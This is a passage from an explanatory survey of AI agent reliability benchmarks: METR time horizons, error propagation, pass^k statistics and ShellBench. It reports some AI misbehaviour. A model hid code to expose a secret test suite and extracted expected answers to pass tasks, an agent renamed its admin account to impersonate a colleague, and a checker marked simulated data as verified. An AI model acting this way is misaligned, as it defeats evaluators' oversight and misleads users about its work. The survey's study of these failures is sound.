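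The benchmark covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Laban and colleagues used real documents of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and added related files that the model did not need, like those an office search might return. In the main experiment, the models had no tools. The score measures how much of the original content survives, and harmless rewording does not lower it. For example, changing 200 grams of butter in a recipe to 800 grams lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kilograms does not.

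| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 10 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a loss of 10 points or more in one round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

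On average, the three best models lost a quarter of the content, and the full set of 19 lost half. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after two edits and 16 points apart after 20, so a short test would not have shown which was safer. When Laban and colleagues extended the runs to 100 edits, losses slowed but did not stop, and GPT-5.4 ended below 60%.

Most of the damage came from a few large failures, not the steady decline that the averages suggest. A typical run had several nearly perfect round trips and then one that destroyed 10 to 30 points' worth of content at once, so someone who checks three or four edits may see only good ones. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the strongest mostly altered it, which is harder to notice.

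The accidents also accumulated more slowly than they would at a constant rate. GPT-5.4 had an accident in 13.9% of first round trips. At that rate, 78% of runs would have had at least one by the tenth round trip, but only 55% did. Differences in difficulty between documents could explain this, and document size did affect scores. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. Removing the unneeded files raised its score on the standard documents from 71.5% to 77.8%.

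Python code was the main exception. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved it without loss, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored at least 98% in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better on code and on repetitive, highly structured text than on ordinary prose. Laban and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this comes from training, because a program can automatically check code and reward a model for getting it right. The models could not run the code they were editing, so their better results did not come from testing their work. A software agent that can run tests has that further advantage, which makes coding results a doubtful guide to a model's reliability in law or accounting.

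Laban and colleagues gave four OpenAI models a simple scaffold that let them read files, write files and run code. All four did worse than they had without these tools, by about six points on average. With the tools, the models processed two to five times as much text and often rewrote whole files instead of using code to edit them, although GPT-5.4 used code far more than GPT-4.1 did.

Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, written after the paper had attracted attention, calls the benchmark a stress test. It points out that commercial products add verification and human oversight, and that the scores do not measure whether users got what they wanted. These are fair limits on the result, but the note gives no figures for how much damage such products prevent. The tested models are also getting old. GPT-4o scored 14.7%, while GPT-5.4,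 which is 16 months newer, scored 71.5%, and the benchmark's published results include nothing from the second half of 2026.

### From the first error to the first symptom

In the running-total and puzzle experiments, the researchers knew the right answer to every step, so they could see an error as soon as it happened. An agent doing real work usually can't detect an error until something goes visibly wrong. Zhao and colleagues measured this delay in 1,184 failed runs by agents doing command-line tasks with models from 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed every run and decided the final labels.

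Failed runs lasted a median of 27 steps. The error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7, the point after which no agent recovered came at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared at about step 16. The median gap between the decisive error and the point of no return was only one step, which left even less room for repair than the other figures suggest.

Zhao and colleagues then tested whether another model could detect failure early enough for the run to recover. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the first part of a run and judged whether it was already lost. When it flagged a run as lost, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught at most 29% of lost runs, usually only after recovery had become impossible. It caught more when it was given the task's requirements as well as its name, because many runs seemed to be going well unless the model knew what the agent was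 supposed to deliver.

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a similar delay in teams of agents that mostly answered research questions. In the 88 of 95 failed runs where they could measure how far through the run the first fault occurred, the median was 18%. The symptom followed a median of 5.5 steps later, after another two-thirds of the run. They counted the symptom as appearing when the system gave its wrong answer or stopped, so part of the delay comes from that definition.

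In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in seven of those runs. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the problem.

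These counts are less certain than Zhao and colleagues' because Claude did all the labelling and no people checked a sample of it, although its choice of first fault fell within one step of an earlier human label in 59% of the 88 runs. Both studies also traced errors backwards from known failures, so they can show where a fatal error began but not how often an early error is fatal. Most of the successful runs that Zhao and colleagues examined also contained errors, but 92% of the successful agents reacted to at least one sign of error before the point of no return, compared with 37% of the agents that failed.

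Wang and colleagues illustrate the harm a delay can do with an example from another group's published records. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent to an earlier state would not have changed the account's name back.

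### From artificial chains to ordinary work

In artificial chains, researchers can change the errors in a record and leave everything else the same, which is how Sinha and colleagues established self-conditioning. When they looked for the effect in published failures of more realistic agents, they could only read the records. They estimated that 20% of failures on one benchmark, 33% on another and 48% on a third resembled self-conditioning. But an agent that repeats its mistakes may be influenced by its earlier errors or may simply be stuck on a hard task, and readers cannot tell which from the record alone.

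The error rates carry over to real tasks less well than the mechanisms do, and they can overstate or understate how often an agent would fail. Some experiments count the first mistake as failure, whereas an agent on a real job may be able to notice a mistake and undo it. But doing well on a chain is, as Sinha and colleagues put it, necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks, where an agent chooses among many possible actions and may have several acceptable plans.

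The chains also leave out the most common source of failure that Zhao and colleagues found. They traced 58% of decisive errors to information that the agent had or could have checked but misused. In 31% of failed runs, the agent acted on an assumption it had not verified, and in 15% it ignored or forgot a stated requirement. One agent got the message "sudo: not found", meaning that a program for running commands as administrator was not installed. It concluded that it lacked permission to create the requested folder and built everything in the wrong place. The running-total task gives the model complete instructions and a correct dictionary, so it has nothing to assume.

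## Benchmarks of whole coding and research tasks

In a benchmark of whole tasks, an agent gets a goal, some instructions and a working computer, and must figure out the rest itself. This is closer to ordinary work than an artificial chain of steps. But whole tasks take a lot of effort to write and check, so a benchmark may contain only a few hundred of them, and its scores have wide margins of error.

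METR, whose data Ord reanalysed, runs one of the best-documented benchmarks of this kind. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes several of its tasks. In one that takes a person about a minute, the agent looks up simple facts on Wikipedia. In another that takes a person 56 minutes, it works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and writes a program to do it. In a third that takes a person eight hours, it has to achieve a 30-fold speedup in a program that tests trading strategies on past data.

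### How testers produce a headline score

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choosing a scaffold and fixing failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then start six independent runs on each task in a separate, larger set. A run stops when it reaches its time or token limit, so a low limit can cause a failure where the model might have succeeded with a higher one. The staff check afterwards whether the model had enough tokens. Each evaluation takes about 1,000 runs and one to two weeks of work.

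Programs grade the runs. Some tasks have a clear right answer, but others produce a number, such as the speed of the finished code, and METR has to set a threshold for success. For most of these, it uses the target it also gave human testers. For a group of eight-hour research tasks, it uses the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. A stricter threshold would lower every agent's success rate even if their work stayed the same.

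An agent can also get a passing grade without doing the task. In METR's (2026) pre-release test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the contents of a secret test suite. On another task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more such cheating in this model than in any public model it had tested in the same standard scaffold, and the model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored those runs. Counting them as successes accepts an exploit as a solution, but if they are counted as failures, the model is treated as unable to do the task.

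The last decision is how to average the task scores. Suppose a benchmark has a family of 16 closely related tasks, all of which an agent solves, and four unrelated tasks, all of which it fails. If every task counts equally, the agent scores 80%. If the 16 related tasks count together as one task, it scores 20%. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, which gives 50% here.

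### The margin of error

Testers can calculate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. If an agent solves a randomly chosen task with probability p, the result of one attempt, scored as 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p). Averaging n independent results divides the variance by n, so

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 80% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, about 3.5 points. Halving that margin requires four times as many tasks.

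Running the same tasks again is easier than writing new ones, but it reduces the margin of error much less. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and an agent with this pattern succeeds half the time on the mixed ones. With one run per task, the margin of error is 9.8 percentage points. Six runs per task reduce it to 8.3 points, and even unlimited runs would leave it at 8.0, because the remaining uncertainty comes from which tasks the designers chose. A tester who treated the 600 runs as 600 separate tasks would report a margin of 4.0 points instead of 8.3.

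Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how often repeated runs agree in METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 models. All of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent given the task's length.

Related tasks cause a similar problem. An agent that cannot use a particular programming library will fail on every task that needs it, so ten such tasks provide less information than ten unrelated ones. If tasks come in groups of m and results within a group have correlation ρ, the standard error grows by a factor of

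√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If a benchmark has 500 tasks, ten from each of 50 software projects, and results within a project have a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error on a score of 80% grows by a factor of 1.67, from 3.5 percentage points to 5.9. The 500 tasks then give about as precise an estimate as 179 unrelated tasks. METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, so the precision of its results depends on the number of families as well as the number of tasks.

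The usual formula is also unreliable on small sets, because it assumes that the average follows a bell curve. For an agent that passes eight tasks out of ten, it gives an interval from 55% to 105%. For an agent that passes all ten, it gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the agent is certain never to fail. A better method, Wilson's interval, includes every true success rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. It gives the 49% to 94% reported earlier for eight out of ten, and 72% to 100% for ten out of ten. Small sets are common even inside large benchmarks. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, so the score of an agent that solves half of those has a margin of about 18 points, before any allowance for families.

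### Comparing two agents

When two agents attempt the same tasks, a tester can compare them more precisely than their separate intervals suggest, because both face the same hard and easy tasks. Suppose agent A solves 400 of 500 tasks and agent B solves 385. If the scores are treated as separate samples, they differ by 3.0 percentage points with a margin of error of 5.1, so B could still be the better agent. But suppose 370 of the solved tasks are the same for both agents, while A alone solves 30 more and B alone solves 15. Only the 45 tasks on which they disagree help show which agent is better. A paired comparison gives the same 3.0-point difference with a margin of 2.6, which is enough to favour A.

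METR ran a paired test when it moved from Vivaria, its own testing software, to Inspect, a system from the UK AI Security Institute. The move also changed the scaffold and the prompts. *Time Horizon 1.1* compares five models in both systems on the older set of 170 tasks. The table gives each model's 50% horizon, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Model | Minutes in Vivaria | Minutes in Inspect | Paired test of task scores |
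|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | Better in Vivaria |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | No clear difference |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | Better in Vivaria |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | No clear difference |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | No clear difference |

All the intervals overlap, but the paired test detected a difference for GPT-4o and o3. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed by a third, and by more minutes than either of theirs, but the test did not find a clear difference in its task scores. A few results on long tasks can change a horizon substantially.

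On the larger set, METR ran three models in both systems and found almost no difference. For instance, o3's horizon was 116 minutes in Vivaria and 119 in Inspect. The difference was much larger on Terminal-Bench, where, as described earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed twice as many tasks in one scaffold as in another. METR tunes its scaffolds on practice tasks, which may partly explain why its results varied less, but the two benchmarks also differ in many other ways.

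### From success rates to a time horizon

A score of 80% depends on the mix of tasks, so it means little to someone whose tasks are longer or shorter. METR therefore converts success rates into a task length.

METR first times contractors, who have about five years' experience on average, as they attempt the tasks. They have much the same instructions and tools as the agents, and try to finish quickly. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task length is two hours. For 29% of the 228 tasks, too few people succeeded or nobody tried, so an expert estimated the time. The contractors do not know the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire about two hours. An experienced member of the team might take much less time.

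The time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent works on it. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems also don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand agents could do one each.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that statisticians use for yes-or-no outcomes, to each agent's results. If t is the length of the task, the predicted chance of success is

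p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

The fitting procedure finds the values of h and β that best match the curve to the agent's successes and failures. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how sharply success falls with length. Doubling a task's length divides the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by 2^β.

A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one. The formula gives those odds when (t/h)^β is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes from METR's report that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These figures imply that β is 0.81, so doubling the length of a task divided GPT-5's odds of success by about 1.8.

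A 50% horizon of two hours does not mean that every two-hour task is a coin toss, as GPT-5's consistent successes and failures show.

The curve also fits some lengths badly. Nguyen and Fithian estimated from the data how difficulty for a model varies with human time, instead of assuming that it rises steadily with the logarithm of time. They found that difficulty hardly changes across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. A model good enough for three-minute tasks is nearly good enough for 30-minute tasks, so moving a horizon from three minutes to 30 takes much less improvement than moving it from 30 minutes to five hours. Their curves predicted results on unseen task families better than METR's on all 12 measures, though the gains came largely from weaker models with horizons of two to 15 minutes.

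### How precise the horizons are

METR calculates its intervals with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the actual set, with some families appearing more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fits the curve again. METR repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of five hours and 20 minutes on the 228 tasks, with an interval from under three hours to just over 12. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted the suite. When an agent solves most of the longest tasks, few failures remain to show the task length at which its success rate drops to half. METR later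 marked all horizons above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

Small analysis decisions affect horizon estimates more when the suite has few tasks hard enough for the newest models. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming extreme. This lowered some recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, while earlier models' horizons changed less. Enlarging the suite from 170 to 228 tasks had earlier raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Horizons from different versions of the suite are therefore not reliably comparable.

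METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times because the fit treats those times as exact. METR timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

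The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves, because an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles every model's horizon but doesn't change the doubling time. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, their faster times would make long tasks look shorter than they are, and this possible bias remains untested. The choice of tasks also affects the trend. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the enlarged one, although the two share most of their tasks.

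### The November 2026 results

METR has since added harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week (Faisal 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). Doubling every 3.6 months means roughly a tenfold increase each year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time that METR measured from 2019 to early 2025.

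The new tasks let METR measure agents that were too capable for the old suite, but the problem with human times remains. Faisal notes that most of the times in the new suite are estimates. The work-week figure is therefore rough, and the evidence for rapid growth is stronger than the evidence for any particular task length.

METR also included research tasks that call for judgment and have no automatic grader. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of the designs useful. There was still some progress, as METR had rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar". In another task, models scored philosophical arguments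 and did worse than people.

The gap could come from training. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and is easier when a program can check for success. A program can test code immediately, but finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take months. If so, progress on graded tasks would overstate progress on work that nobody can grade quickly. METR has too few judgment tasks to estimate a horizon for such work or show how fast that horizon is growing. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

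### Extrapolating to 99%

METR publishes horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%, and gives several reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks. Those tasks would have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. The result would also depend heavily on the method of analysis and on any broken tasks. In a set of 100 tasks, for example, a single task that nobody could solve would account for the one failure that a 99% success rate allows.

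The curves can still be extended, and the table does this starting from GPT-5's 50% horizon of 137 minutes. The middle column uses the constant hazard from Ord's model. The right-hand column uses METR's own logistic curve for GPT-5, reconstructed from the 50% and 80% figures that METR read off it.

| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
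| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 29 seconds |
| 99.9% | 12 seconds | 2 seconds |

The constant-hazard model is already wrong at 80% success, where it predicts a horizon of 44 minutes for GPT-5 instead of 25. At 99%, the constant-hazard and logistic estimates differ by a factor of four, and the logistic estimate is sensitive to small changes in the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon. That ratio ranged from a sixth to a quarter in METR's 2025 study. With the logistic method, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be 22 seconds at a sixth and 83 seconds at a quarter.

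It is also unclear what a 29-second horizon would mean. Tasks under a minute in METR's suite are mostly single steps, and in one of them the model only has to pick the shell script from four file names. The 2025 study found a jump in success rates between these tasks and the longer ones. An agent that answers half-minute questions correctly 99% of the time may do worse on the first half-minute of a real repair in an unfamiliar project.

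METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates, doubling every 207 and 204 days in the 2025 study. If so, the ratio between the horizons will stay fixed. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a curve as steep as GPT-5's would have a 99% horizon of about nine minutes, compared with 35 minutes under a constant hazard. The 99% horizon would reach any given length about eight doublings after the 50% horizon, or 29 months later at the current pace.

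The agreement between the 50% and 80% horizons is good evidence for the middle of the curve but weak evidence for its high-reliability end. Suppose an agent fails 2% of tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, perhaps because it misreads a certain kind of instruction. For an agent like GPT-5, this would shorten the 50% horizon by about 5% and the 80% horizon by about 12%, which are both smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimates. Both horizons could keep doubling every few months. But the agent would succeed at most 98% of the time, even on the shortest tasks, so it would have no 99% horizon until somebody fixed the cause of those failures.

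## Repeated runs and altered conditions

A time horizon is an average over many tasks and runs, so it does not show whether an agent that completes a task once would do so again. To find out, testers have to run the agent on the same task several times. Some also reword the instructions, make a tool fail or switch the scaffold, because conditions in daily use rarely match those of a test exactly.

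### One success or an unbroken run

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. The two are equal when k is 1. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, and the gap between them depends on how the failures are spread over the tasks.

Suppose two agents both succeed on 50% of single attempts. Agent A has a 50% chance of success on every task. Agent B always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest.

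| Attempts (k) | A: pass@k | A: pass^k | B: pass@k | B: pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 6% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 50% | 50% |

Real agents fall between two extremes, having the same chance of success on every case and always solving some cases while always failing the rest. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites an early result from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In 2024, GPT-4o solved 61% of the benchmark's retail cases on a single attempt, but only 25% on all eight attempts. An agent with a 61% chance on every case would have solved about 2% of them all eight times.

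The right measure depends on the consequences of a failed attempt and on whether anyone can recognise a successful one. A company that uses an agent for the same payroll job every month needs every run to work, so it needs pass^k. An attacker using an agent to break into a network may need only one success, and failed attempts may have little consequence. If an attack works 5% of the time and attempts are independent, 50 attempts have a 92% chance of including a success, so an agent that is too unreliable for payroll can still be a danger to the company's network.

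If the company instead gives the agent 1,000 different tasks once each, pass@1 is enough to predict the number of failures, since A and B would each fail about 500.

Testers estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, they look at every possible group of k runs and count the groups that contain a success, or only successes:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

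pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If five of six runs succeed, there are 15 ways to choose four of them, and five of those groups contain only successes, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every group contains at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power is a simpler way to estimate pass^4, but it gives 48% here and is too high on average. For an agent with a true success rate of 50%, pass^4 is 6.25%. Estimates from six runs average 6.25% with the formula and 13% with the shortcut.

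### How often agents repeat a success

Rabanser and colleagues divide reliability into four dimensions. Consistency means getting the same result under the same conditions, and robustness means maintaining performance when conditions change. Predictability means that an agent's stated confidence indicates whether it is right, and safety means that its failures do limited harm.

The study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. The first was GAIA, whose 165 tasks require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second was a set of 26 airline cases from τ-bench, which excluded 24 cases with errors. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off random sampling of words where a model allowed it, but runs still differed because of rounding effects that depend on server load.

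For a task on which an agent succeeds in a fraction p̂ of its runs, they define

outcome consistency = (2p̂ − 1)²

and then average over tasks. Five successes score 1, and so do five failures. Four successes out of five score 0.36, and three score 0.04. They give the example of an airline agent that approves the same refund request in three of five attempts, so that two customers in identical circumstances could get opposite answers.

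The preprint used an earlier version of the formula that gave every mixed result a score of zero, so its consistency figures are not comparable with the current ones. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, explains the correction. The corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. Two runs of the same task end differently about 28% of the time at a score of 0.55, and about 8% of the time at 0.87.

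A high consistency score can mean that an agent fails consistently. The least accurate agent on the dashboard solves 16.7% of tasks and has a consistency of 0.80, while the most accurate solves 80.0% and has a consistency of 0.85. Rabanser and colleagues also find that small models are often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, which makes their runs vary more. But some small models may be consistent because many tasks are too hard for them.

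Even when runs had the same outcome, the steps leading to it could differ. Agents tended to use similar kinds of actions in each run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied widely. This variation makes their work harder to audit and its cost harder to predict.

ShellBench, a newer benchmark, has 100 everyday tasks modelled on more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. A typical task combines a request of about 40 words with nearly 200 files, including emails, receipts and outdated records. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, reports 53,100 runs by 12 models in five scaffolds. GPT-6 Astra did best, with a pass@1 of 62.5%. It completed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 48.8% all three times. So it failed all three attempts on about a quarter of the tasks and had mixed results on another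 quarter. An AI judge graded most runs, each only once, so some of the variation may come from the judge.

The 62.5% also reflects a strict standard, because a run passes only if it meets every requirement. In one *ShellBench* task (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to choose a restaurant for a group and name the files that support its choice. Of 846 attempts, 828 picked the right restaurant and 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they did not name all the required files. The error rate on this task is about 2% for a user who needs only the right restaurant and 74% for one who must also be able to check the reasoning.

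A December revision of the paper extends the results to 84,600 attempts by 19 models. GPT-6 Astra still leads, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scores 58.8%. The judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, was also tested and came third. The published data do not show which attempts the researchers repeated after technical failures. The scores for 79 of the 94 combinations of model and scaffold, including all 59 in the November results, can be reproduced from archived records.

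### Sixteen right answers in a row

The tasks in ShellBench are hard enough that some inconsistency is unsurprising. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind, consists of questions that most people can answer in about a minute. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four closely related versions. In one prompt, the model has to count the coffee mugs without rising steam in the foreground of a picture. More than half of the prompts include an image.

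Each of the 18 models answered every prompt six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to estimate how often a model would pass the stricter test described earlier, which requires 16 right answers in a family with no wrong ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Their estimated pass rate on the stricter test averaged 85.8%, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

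If every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong, these five models would have passed only about 60% of families. They did better because they made many of their mistakes repeatedly on the same prompts. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times, and half from prompts on which its answers varied.

These figures are not base rates for simple questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had made an error on it in four tries, and they selected the variants in a similar way. Sixteen of the 18 tested models came out after the prompts were collected, so the selection did not target those models directly. It still favoured questions that language models tend to get wrong, so a random sample of simple questions would probably produce fewer errors.

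People also made mistakes on these prompts, answering 90.8% of the original versions correctly without tools. That figure is inflated because Kelly and colleagues had removed any prompt that fewer than three of four people solved. Twelve of the models had a higher single-answer score, but their scores covered all four versions of the prompts. Nobody tested whether a person could give 16 correct answers in a row.

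A refusal also counts as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, which lowered its family score from 67.4% to 63.0%. Refusals and mistakes both interrupt the work of a user who needs an answer every time, but a refusal is easy to notice.

Kelly and colleagues left out tools and scaffolds so that the results would reflect the model alone, and each prompt requires only one reply. In a long task, an agent has many more chances to make the same small mistakes, and some chances to correct them, so the scores can't be used directly as failure rates for agents.

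### Whether capability makes reliability redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability must be measured separately from capability unless a model is always right, in which case it is also consistent and its confidence is easy to calibrate. Current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

If runs are independent, pass^5 must lie between the fifth power of pass@1 and pass@1 itself, which limits how large such differences can be. For an agent with a pass@1 of 80%, pass^5 can be anywhere from 33% to 80%. At 99%, the range narrows to between 95% and 99%. The objection is therefore weak at 80% but becomes stronger as accuracy approaches 100%.

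Results for current models fit both views. On single prompts in *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra succeeds 96.8% of the time on one attempt (pass@1) and 94.9% of the time on all four attempts (pass^4), so repeating a prompt adds few failures. On ShellBench, the same model's success rate drops from 62.5% on one attempt to 48.8% when all three attempts must succeed. Greater capability has nearly removed the variation between runs on short questions, but not on tasks with many files and requirements.

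Rabanser and colleagues' main claim is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. The newest models on their dashboard, all of which now have successors, are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Accuracy rose noticeably with these models. Reliability improved slightly on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

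Part of this contrast comes from the scales. Accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability varies less because even the weakest agent gets credit for failing consistently and for doing no worse than usual when a tool breaks. The two measures are also more closely related than the claim might suggest, since the six most reliable agents are also the six most accurate.

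The small number of tasks also limits the findings. With 26 airline cases, each case is worth almost four percentage points, and an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 15 points if each case counts once. Running each case five times gives a good measure of consistency on those cases but little evidence about other cases. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold for each benchmark and acknowledge that other scaffolds could give different results.

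### Reworded requests, broken tools and different scaffolds

To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o reword every task in five ways. In separate runs, they made tools fail with a probability of 20%, or changed details of the data such as field names and date formats. They scored each agent by dividing its accuracy under the altered conditions by its normal accuracy, and capped the score at 1.

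Twelve of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, and nine did so when formats changed. Only two kept that much when the instructions were worded differently, and the most sensitive agent lost 24% of its accuracy. The most accurate agent lost 10%, which would turn a score of 80% into about 72%.

A broken tool does less damage than a reworded instruction, possibly because a failed tool usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again, while nothing alerts it to a misread instruction. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a travel-booking agent that correctly books a flight for "Friday morning" but searches for the wrong date when a colleague asks for "Friday AM". They caution that they tested only some of the faults and changes that agents encounter in practice.

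Kelly and colleagues used families of prompts, each with four slightly different versions. The variants were about as hard as the originals, but a model that failed one version was only slightly more likely than usual to fail another. For the top 12 models, most families with any failures had them on only one version. A good answer to one version of a request therefore does not rule out failures on near-copies of it.

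Different companies' models often failed on the same version of a question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three versions together received only 11 wrong answers. Asking a second model to check the first would probably have helped little on a question like that.

A model's score also depends on how much it reasons before answering, which users can often set. At high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of the families, compared with 63.1% at low effort. Its score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following prompts, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. A company that chooses lower effort to save money cannot assume it will get the published rate, and paying for higher effort may not reduce the errors it cares about.

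Across all the models tested in ShellBench, changing the scaffold had a smaller effect than changing the model. Koc and colleagues found a median spread of 47.9 points between models and 8.3 points between scaffolds. Among the five best models, however, the spread was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 points between scaffolds. In the scaffold Pi, GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 61.0%. In Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 55.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 63.0%. A company choosing among the leading models therefore needs to test them in the scaffold it will use.

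### Confidence as a warning

An agent that sometimes fails is easier to supervise if its stated confidence shows which answers to check. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task and measured two properties of the ratings.

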